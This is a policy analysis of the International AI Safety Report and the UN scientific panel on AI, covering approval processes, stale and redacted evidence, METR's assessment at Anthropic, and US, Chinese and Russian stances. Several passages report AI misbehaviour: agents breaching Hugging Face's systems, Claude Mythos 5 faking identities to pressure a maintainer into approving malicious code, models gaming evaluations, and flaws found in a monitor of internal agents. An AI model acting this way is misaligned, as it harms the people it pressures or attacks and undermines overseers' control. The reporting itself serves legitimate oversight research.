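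Smaller changes also had a cumulative effect. According to the Berlin draft, "more than half" of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 billion tonnes out of 2,000 billion, had occurred in the previous 40 years. China questioned the authors' high confidence in this claim. The final text uses "about half" and leaves out the tonnages.

### Compromise in the synthesis report

When governments approved the synthesis report that autumn, they deleted a 156-word box of findings on the central aim of the UN climate treaty, preventing dangerous interference with the climate. A longer box on the same subject had survived in the report on impacts. Elsewhere they mostly added qualifications. The draft had stated that keeping warming below 2°C "will require" total carbon dioxide emissions to stay under about 2,900 billion tonnes. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report,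 27 October* (2014), Brazil found this too prescriptive, and Saudi Arabia wanted figures for lower probabilities of success. The approved sentence is harder to read, with two new footnotes and the phrases "multi-model results show" and "would require", but it keeps the number.

De Pryck (2021), in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, found that the authors and governments who produced this summary reached consensus on the document as a whole, not on individual statements, because each wanted its own perspective somewhere in the text. If that is right, approval by the IPCC's governments is closer to the UN Panel's "broad consensus" than the formal rules suggest, since a government may have accepted one sentence because it got its way on another.

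Authors can also resist pressure from governments. At the same session, Britain wanted to add that the oceans were acidifying faster than at any time in the last 65 million years. An author replied that the evidence was inadequate, and the claim stayed out. A year earlier, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had opposed the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on total emissions for a given amount of warming. The authors had expected this opposition and prepared for it, according to *Changing climate change*, and the idea made it into the summary.

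Mach and colleagues give the most favourable account of approval. All eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments grew between the government draft and the final version, by 17% to 53%. The summary on impacts had 886 changes, of which its authors made 598 before the plenary opened, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Chris Field, one of the team, had co-chaired the working group that wrote this summary, and called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The word counts are reliable despite his involvement, but they cannot measure importance, since the loss of one chart may matter more than a hundred clarifications.

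### Influence with and without a vote

Governments formally have equal power to block a sentence, but they don't participate equally. Hughes counted recorded interventions in the sessions that approved the three working group summaries of the sixth assessment, and found that the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of them, while China made 3%. A country with one delegate cannot attend two contact groups at once. The 2023 session ended two days late, after many delegates had gone home. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) quotes one delegate who protested that those struggling the most were the ones leaving.

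Governments can also influence a text through its authors. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined 3,646 government comments on the draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 mitigation report. IPCC authors took up 31% of the comments and deleted text in response to 8%. They were more receptive to the governments of the countries where they worked. They were an estimated 20 or so percentage points more likely to take up a comment when academics from the commenting country made up about a third of the writing team than when there were none. Crippa and Bayer suspect that authors favour these governments because they hope for appointments and research money, and doubt that governments pressure them directly. Their survey experiment with IPCC authors found no such favouritism, but the sample was too small to rule it out.

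Excluding governments would not remove this kind of bias from the AI panels, many of whose experts work at American universities. The bias would also be harder to detect, because neither panel has to publish its review comments. The IPCC publishes its comments, which made Crippa and Bayer's study possible.

### What approval is worth

The case for approval assumes that governments find it hard to disown what they have approved. In 2018 they approved the IPCC's summary of its report on 1.5°C of warming, but De Pryck notes that the United States had it recorded at the meeting that its approval did not endorse all the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report because others might use it to demand stronger action. So approval did not commit these governments to much. But they were objecting to how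 others might use the report, which is a weaker position than saying that the science is wrong.

Where governments must approve a summary, a hostile one can also block it. The UN's seventh *Global Environment Outlook*, written by 287 scientists from 82 countries, was the first to appear without a summary for policymakers. The United States skipped the approval meeting until the end, when it joined by teleconference to say it could not agree with most of the report, according to e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*.

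Line-by-line approval would therefore be a mistake for either AI panel. It would give the governments with most at stake a veto over the findings that matter most to their rivals, and some findings would be out of date before delegates approved them. Approval would have one benefit for the UN Panel, since delegates checking each line against the chapters would probably have caught the errors in its first executive summary.

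It would be better to publish first and ask governments to endorse particular findings afterwards. The Global Dialogue of 2027, which is meant to look for "common understandings", could ask for these endorsements. A government that rejected a finding would have to do so in public, and others could still read it. In Berlin the sentence disappeared, and the summary did not show that anyone had objected to it.

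### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Scholars of environmental policy have a standard way to judge such arrangements, set out in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003). The paper argued that scientific advice is more likely to affect decisions if the people who receive it find it credible, salient and legitimate. Advice is credible if its evidence and reasoning are scientifically adequate, salient if it bears on a decision the reader faces, and legitimate if the process was fair and respected the values and interests of those affected. Audiences may disagree, so a report can be legitimate in London but not in Beijing. Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to improve one quality usually weaken the others to some extent.

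Their evidence comes from case studies, many of them collected by Mitchell, Clark and colleagues (2006) in *Global Environmental Assessments*. Frank Biermann's chapter on India describes distrust of early climate assessments that had few Indian authors. A dispute from that period helps explain the distrust. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American think tank, ranked India, China and Brazil among the five largest emitters of greenhouse gases. Two Indian environmentalists, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, objected that the ranking treated methane from poor farmers' rice fields like carbon dioxide from rich people's cars. They mainly challenged the ranking's fairness, which better measurements would not have fixed. Case studies cannot separate a report's effect on a government from other influences, but the pattern is plausible, and it recurred in Berlin.

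By these tests, the Safety Report is strongest on credibility, because specialists write it, it labels industry sources, and no government can soften its findings. It is salient for countries that build or regulate frontier models, but much less salient for a health ministry choosing a translation tool. Its legitimacy is limited because fewer than 30 countries nominate advisers and a scientist chosen by Britain makes the final decisions on its content.

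The UN Panel has a much better claim to legitimacy, since the General Assembly appointed its members, who come from every region. But legitimacy also depends on process, and outsiders cannot check how the panel handles conflicts of interest or reaches consensus. Its breadth makes it salient to more governments, but it does not cover the uses of AI that most worry rival military powers. Its credibility is less settled than its legitimacy or salience, because members wrote the first report in about six weeks.

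### One scientist, two panels

Yoshua Bengio leads both bodies, though he has final say over the text only for the Safety Report. The overlap is useful because the UN Panel could take much of its account of frontier risk from the Safety Report and spend its limited time on subjects such as languages and jobs. It should also help keep the two accounts consistent. Bommasani warns that parallel efforts to form a scientific consensus can fragment it. For instance, if the two panels defined loss of control differently, each government could quote whichever definition suited it.

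The same closeness makes shared mistakes more likely. Suppose each report has a one in ten chance of being wrong on some point. If the two teams worked independently, both would be wrong about one time in a hundred. If the UN Panel took the point from the Safety Report, both would be wrong one time in ten, and a reader who found the claim in both would learn nothing from the second. The real situation lies between these two cases, since the panel's members read other sources and argue with one another.

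Distrust can spread in the same way. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how a false prediction about Himalayan glaciers in the IPCC's 2007 report and the leak of climate scientists' emails in 2009 gave sceptics new reasons to doubt the whole organisation. Because Bengio heads both AI panels, a scandal at one would damage the other. Even without a scandal, Bengio is outspoken about catastrophic risk and critical of AI companies, and a government that rejects those views can dismiss both reports without addressing their evidence. Salvaggio has already blamed Bengio's concerns for the UN Panel's definition of AI.

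The UN Panel could reduce the problem by stating which of its findings rest mainly on the Safety Report, and by having people who worked on neither report review its chapters on risk. Appointing a new chair for one of the bodies would reduce it more. That change would be easier to make at the Safety Report, because its countries extend the arrangement a step at a time. But it would be hard to find a successor whom other scientists respect as much and whom sceptical governments distrust less.

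## What evidence do the panels miss?

The panels miss evidence that appears after a report has gone to press, evidence that stays inside AI companies, and evidence held by armed forces and intelligence services, whose work the UN Panel is not allowed to examine. Neither government approval nor a new chair would give the panels this evidence.

### How old the evidence is

Unlike the Safety Report, the UN Panel's preliminary report gives no cut-off date, but its charts of test scores run to April or May 2026.

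| Report | Newest evidence | Published | Age of that evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, first edition | Early December 2024 | January 2025 | 24 months |
| Safety Report, second edition | November 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| UN Panel, preliminary report | About May 2026 | July 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Each report came out within about two months of its newest evidence, so the evidence ages mostly after publication, while governments wait for the next edition. In the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the length of tasks that AI agents can finish has recently been doubling every 4.6 months. If that pace continues, the true length is a third greater than the printed one two months after the newest evidence. After 14 months, when a yearly report is about to be replaced, it is about eight times the printed one, unless a Key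 Update has come out in the meantime.

Individual findings can be much older than the cut-off. The UN Panel reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on AI engineering tasks of up to two hours, but that their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. It added that AI had improved since those tests, so the results were "a floor, not a ceiling". Most of the other capability figures in the two series lack this useful label.

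### Four statements checked in December 2026

In January 2025, the first edition of the Safety Report judged that AI agents were improving fast but still struggled with work that takes many steps. That remained a fair description in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The model still fell short on most projects, but it matched a paid professional on about two in five, so "struggle" is no longer the right word. Anthropic's table also gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is only weeks older, so an assessment that closed in October 2026 would have missed about half of the rise.

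The second edition went out of date even faster. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than "reliably", so the two figures do not give an exact rate of progress. But a ministry still planning around half-hour tasks would have been far behind. If its officials had applied the UN Panel's doubling time of four to seven months to the half-hour figure, they would have expected tasks of one and a half to four hours, which is still too low but much closer.

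Bengio and colleagues also stated that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Within months, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. People stopped them, so the incident was not a loss of control under that definition and does not contradict the statement. But the statement is much less reassuring than it was in February, because a reader could easily have taken it to mean that nothing like this incident would happen soon.

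The fourth statement is a forecast. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that, if the trend continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. The trend continued, and five months later agents had reached the lower end of that range.

The panels' descriptions of what AI could or could not yet do went out of date within about a year. The doubling time and the forecast lasted better because they gave readers reason to expect change. Findings about the weaknesses of tests have lasted best. Bengio and colleagues warned that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

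In the Safety Report's second edition, Bengio and colleagues also described AI's abilities as uneven. That has held up too, although models are now weak at different tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which METR, the non-profit evaluator, asked models to do work that requires judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is much harder for a computer to check whether a model has chosen a good research direction.

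Old figures are a particular problem between rivals, because officials in Washington or Beijing may hear about their own companies' newest systems within weeks but have only last year's report on the other side's. Each government would then compare its own current systems with its rival's older ones and overestimate its lead.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Publishing more quickly would not give the panels evidence that companies never publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much of this evidence there is. It examined how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. The UN Panel had covered the same question using two public benchmarks and a reported figure that developers were using AI to write 75% of their new code.

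METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment. Its staff neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out, so they studied records rather than testing the models.

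Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

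The published part of the case rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this substantially uncertain.

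Even the index depended on information from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument very hard to defend. A panel that reviews published research would have had evidence only from the public models.

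Anthropic's risk report from August poses a similar problem. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher overall figure plausible. METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the UN Panel had quoted the public version in a brief, the quotation would have been accurate but would still have misled readers.

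### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted information. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in method, as opposed to more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

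This is the evidence a rival government would most want. Suppose a Chinese developer moves at the old pace for a year. Over that year, Anthropic would pull ahead by roughly four months of old-pace progress if it moved 1.3 times as fast, and by two years if it moved three times as fast. METR considered both speeds possible. A government deciding whether to accept a limit on AI development would need to know which is closer to the truth, and such doubts can prevent an agreement.

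Details about bottlenecks may be even more valuable than the speed. If a chip shortage is holding Anthropic back, a cap on computing power would slow it down, and its rivals might want one. If most of its gains come from better methods, the same cap would slow it much less. The forecasts would help a rival judge how long it had before the gap became too wide to close.

But the same evidence would help the rival catch up. An engineer who knows which changes in method worked can skip the ones that did not. Anthropic said its redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is convenient for the company but believable, and a Chinese company in the same position would have the same reason to withhold such information.

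The next edition of the Safety Report can cite METR's estimate, but its writers will not be able to weigh the evidence behind it. They will have to take METR's word, and METR itself wrote that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR also disclosed that its criticism of redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. That gives a sceptical official in Beijing another reason not to treat the Californian non-profit's findings as settled.

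### Military and secret work

Governments created the third gap in the panels' evidence when they limited the UN Panel to what the UN General Assembly's draft called "the non-military domain". A separate General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers weapons, systems that support military operations, and the consequences for arms control, but not civilian AI.

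Diplomats can divide AI into civilian and military uses, but a general-purpose model may serve either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes how a frontier model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. On CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known flaws in real software, 2026 models succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier. The panel could discuss what these capabilities mean for companies, hospitals and banks, but not what a military cyber unit might do with the same model.

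Because of the exclusion, the panel's work on chemical and biological risk is mostly about whether AI can give novices and private groups the expertise they lack. A state weapons programme already has experts, laboratories and materials. AI might speed up its work or suggest something new, but studies of novices do not measure those effects. A government that relied on them could overestimate or underestimate the danger from a rival's programme.

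The second edition of the Safety Report has no chapter on military AI either. Bengio and colleagues report that groups associated with states use AI in cyberattacks, but their evidence includes security analyses by AI companies, which mainly see activity on their own services. A military unit that ran an open model on its own computers would not appear in those analyses.

If the General Assembly dropped the exclusion of military AI, the UN Panel could usefully review the published research on it, but still could not see secret programmes. The panel will probably miss more evidence over time, since it expects national security considerations to restrict access to the most powerful models.

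### Who could fill the gaps

Evaluators who work inside the companies are the most promising source of unpublished evidence. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

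OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

METR began its assessment of Anthropic two months before the October announcement, so the assessment's heavy redactions are not a fair test of the new terms. If Anthropic keeps future redactions narrow, outsiders should be able to check more of the next assessment.

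Embedded evaluators may find it easier to publish evidence of danger than of strength. Bot Mutiny also reports on a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this. Such a finding embarrasses a company but does not help competitors train a better model. A panel could use it to explain how monitoring fails, which is useful to any government that has AI agents to supervise, including a rival one.

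No government is a party to these arrangements. Both companies are American, and none of the four evaluators is Chinese or Russian. The Chinese government can read what the evaluators publish about American companies, but it has no say in who the evaluators are or what they examine. The US government learns nothing from the evaluators about Chinese companies.

Tests run jointly by government institutes would involve states directly. When the international network of AI safety institutes first met in November 2024, its ten members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China or Russia. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and published the lessons. Publication was easy because anyone could already download the model. The network can't force a developer to hand over a secret model. The UN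 Panel lists the network among several venues it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

A single institute may see more than the panels do if a company trusts it. Bot Mutiny reports, citing Anthropic, that in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. Britain and its allies may learn a lot from such tests, but Chinese and Russian officials have to rely on what the institute and the company decide to disclose.

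The network could do most for rival states by testing more open models, including Chinese ones, and inviting Chinese researchers to take part. Either side could then repeat the tests on its own computers without trusting the other. The network could also publish results between the panels' yearly reports. The tests would still leave out unreleased models, and nobody is likely to invite a rival's scientists to test a military model.

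## How have the United States, China and Russia treated the two bodies?

More evidence would help only if governments were willing to use it, and none of these three is known to have given anything up because of what either body found. The United States helped launch the Safety Report but later declined to put its name to it, and it voted against appointing the UN Panel's members. China has backed both bodies and made the UN Panel part of its own plans for governing AI. Russia has never taken part in the Safety Report, but in late 2026 it presented itself as a champion of the UN Panel.

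| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Took part | Took part | Absent |
| Government nominee to the Safety Report | 2024 and 2025 only | Every edition | Never |
| Vote on the UN Panel's members, February 2026 | Against | In favour | In favour |
| Draft resolution on the UN Panel, November 2026 | Against | Probably in favour | Introduced it |
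| Nationals on the UN Panel, in a personal capacity | 2 | 2 | 1 |

### The United States

The United States used to support this kind of work. In March 2024 it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. A Commerce Department official then advised Bengio on the interim report and the first full edition. The full edition came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump returned to office.

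The Trump administration stayed involved at first. In July 2025 the UK government's list still included an American nominee, a new one whom the administration had presumably chosen. Bengio later confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request to explain the decision.

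The United States' refusal to sign the non-binding report probably had more to do with its wider withdrawal from international bodies than with the report's content. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) had called for removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk, but Bengio and colleagues had already dropped bias and the environment from the second edition. The United States was also leaving much larger bodies. In January 2026 its withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization took effect, and it announced that it would leave the IPCC too.

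At the UN, the United States let the General Assembly create the panel without a vote in August 2025. A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the panel's 40 nominees came before the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. It lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, Newsday reported. The result shows how isolated the United States was, but 72 of the 193 members cast no vote, so it does not show that the whole world endorsed the panel.

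Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the UN panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), she wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also accused it of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

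The UN Panel cannot regulate anything, so the charge is wrong if taken literally. The panel's members had not yet met, so it was not an objection to their findings either. Lovelace's worry makes more sense as a prediction that a scientific panel would be the first step towards rules. António Guterres gave that prediction some support. On the day of the vote he called the panel "a foundational step", though towards scientific understanding, and nine months later he called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight. The panel's defenders can reply that governments would still have to negotiate any such framework, and that the United States could refuse to join.

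The United States has no representatives on the panel, although Euronews also wrote that it still had "two representatives". Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer serve in a personal capacity, and the US government voted against the list that included them. The American scientists who wrote and reviewed the second edition of the Safety Report didn't represent their government either. Beijing can learn from their work what some leading American researchers believe, but not what the White House would accept.

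Trump's tone on AI risk changed during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

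The administration went some way towards accepting that AI is dangerous, but it did not move closer to either panel. Putting the head of national intelligence in charge suggests that it wants to rely on its own sources. This is understandable, since American agencies can learn things about Chinese laboratories that no panel of volunteers will. However, such evidence is almost useless for persuading China.

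The Safety Report has had more influence on California than on the federal government, which is not known to have based any policy on it since Trump returned to office. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who both wrote for the second edition, were the lead writers of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites the first edition. California's legislature drew on the California report for SB 53, a law signed in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Rival states negotiate with the federal government rather than with California, but SB 53 applies to several of the companies whose models they most want to know about.

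### China

The United States sent Commerce Department officials to advise on the Safety Report, while China has always sent a professor, Yi Zeng. Each edition therefore lists China at the front, though no Chinese ministry has commented on the text.

Chinese state media presented the Safety Report's second edition partly as recognition of China's own work. China Daily emphasised that the edition had highlighted China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which sorts risks into categories and sets out countermeasures, and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. This is evidence that the Safety Report was written with knowledge of Chinese policy. Evidence that the report has influenced Chinese policy is much harder to find, and the Chinese government is not known to have changed a rule because of it.

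China's support for the UN Panel is easier to explain, because the panel fits the system of AI governance that China already wanted. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 treated the UN as the main channel for AI governance and supported creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue under it, a month before the General Assembly created both. At the same conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China was still building up that organization in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Around the same time, the leaders of the G7, which does not include China, met the heads of frontier AI companies at Évian in France.

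*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China released another proposal in October 2026, the "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. The intended audience is large, since the advisory body that proposed the UN Panel had found that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue are open to all members, and a government that supports both gains goodwill and gives up little.

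China's state news agency, Xinhua, has reported the UN Panel's work without much comment. Its July article quoted Guterres and the two co-chairs, the sort of official sources Xinhua usually quotes, and did not mention the panel's Chinese members. In September, Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) identified OpenAI and Hugging Face as American companies but did not use the breach to attack American AI. It repeated the press release's most alarming phrase, as Western outlets had.

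The fullest Chinese response is an academic commentary, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), which a Fudan University research centre in Shanghai published on the day the Global Dialogue opened. The commentators thought the preliminary report's main contribution was to move AI governance from "a competition of opinions" to a consensus based on evidence. They praised it for putting developing countries at the centre and welcomed its account of open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, both released by Chinese companies. They also wrote that the panel's members had reached "a high degree of scientific consensus" on several core issues, a stronger claim than the panel's own disclaimer allows.

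The Fudan commentators mixed praise with criticism. They noted that all the listed donors were governments of developed countries or a private foundation, and warned that such support must bring more than "the input of agendas". They thought company self-assessment was far from enough once agents were working in the real world, and wanted independent testing and shared channels for reporting incidents. They also recommended early study of subjects including export controls on chips and international ways to verify what happened after an agent causes damage.

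That last suggestion goes beyond anything the UN Panel can do now. It would require Chinese companies to reveal more, and the commentary does not discuss whether they would. Fudan is a state university, but its scholars cannot commit the government, and no official proposal has yet matched theirs. Fudan University also describes the membership of Jian Wang and Haitao Song as a sign of China's active engagement, which wrongly treats individual members as evidence of their government's position. Euronews made a similar mistake about the Americans, though the Chinese members' participation is at least consistent with their government's position.

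China has given up little by supporting the UN Panel so far, because the Panel can neither inspect Chinese laboratories nor oblige China to do anything. American hostility also makes China look cooperative by comparison. China's support may still be sincere, but it has not yet faced a finding that would be hard to accept.

### Russia

Russia has not taken part in the Safety Report. In September 2024 it tried to amend the Pact for the Future, whose annex promised the UN scientific panel. The amendment would have protected states' domestic affairs from UN intervention, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. Russia still voted in February 2026 to appoint the UN Panel's members, who include Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank.

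In the autumn of 2026 Russia introduced a draft resolution on supporting the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. It went to the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and development questions. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), an article from RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, gives the government's account. The draft was meant to review the first yearly cycle "in an intergovernmental format" and confirm that member states supported the two mechanisms. It affirmed the UN's central coordinating role and called for technology transfer, the protection of languages and cultures, and stronger "digital sovereignty".

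Other governments complained that the draft would create parallel negotiations, quoted selectively from the Dialogue co-chairs' summary and focused too much on open-source technology. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, said that Russia had removed the most disputed passages during negotiations, but the changes did not satisfy those governments. In late November the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57.

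Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release, gives 47, while RAPSI and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) give 42. The UN's figure is more likely to be right. It brings the total to 183 votes, the same as in the vote on sand and dust storms at that meeting and one fewer than in the vote on trade. The Russian figure would mean that about five delegations skipped only the AI vote.

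The opponents gave different reasons:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. This was probably still a complaint about open source.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
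- Britain said that the vote itself showed the lack of consensus.

Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay also voted against the draft. Cuba supported it and said developing countries needed a real part in making AI and its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the UN Panel and the Dialogue. China's vote does not appear in these accounts, but China has argued for most of what the draft contained.

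European governments voted in February to appoint the UN Panel's members, and in November they voted against a Russian draft about the panel. They said they objected to the draft and not the panel, which is consistent with their record, since several of them had worked hard to keep governments from steering the panel's work. The 79 to 57 vote is therefore not a measure of support for the panel. An intergovernmental review of the panel's first year might have given governments a way to steer it. The draft alone would probably not have changed the panel's independence, but diplomats could get into the habit of negotiating a resolution every year, and the next one might comment on the panel's findings.

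Chumakov told Sputnik, a state outlet, that Russia had deliberately kept the text free of political overtones, but he also described its supporters in political terms, as countries that did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future. According to RAPSI, he accused some opponents of resisting the draft's priorities for helping developing countries. Zambia's abstention counts against this explanation. EconoTimes reports that Zambia was concerned that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Russia is not among the UN Panel's listed donors.

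The draft goes to the full General Assembly in December 2026. It will probably pass because the same members vote there, though some may change their votes. Russia's support is about the panel's place in the UN and what developing countries should get from AI. Russian officials have said much less in public about the panel's evidence on AI agents or loss of control, and no Russian policy is known to rely on that evidence.

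### Bengio at the Security Council

The United States, China and Russia are all permanent members of the Security Council. Bengio criticised AI companies there on 23 September 2026, two days after the UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach. Lovelace had asked the UN in February to concentrate on peace and security, so even the United States accepted that the UN had work to do in this forum.

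Unlike the UN Panel, the Security Council can discuss military AI, and its members include states that own many of the world's weapons. It is therefore a good place to get the attention of rival governments. It is poorly suited to settling what the science shows, because its members hear speeches rather than review evidence, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Besides Bengio, the Council heard from a Microsoft executive, Frederick Humphries, that autumn. He said attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered weakness into a working attack, according to another EconoTimes report. Neither speech obliged any government to respond.

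### Scientists without their governments

American and Chinese scientists have gone further on their own than their governments have through either panel. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in England. Later meetings were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

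In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. These are policy recommendations, which neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel makes. The scientists could agree on them partly because they did not have to consider how their governments would check compliance. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, they asked for red lines that other countries could verify, which is a much harder problem.

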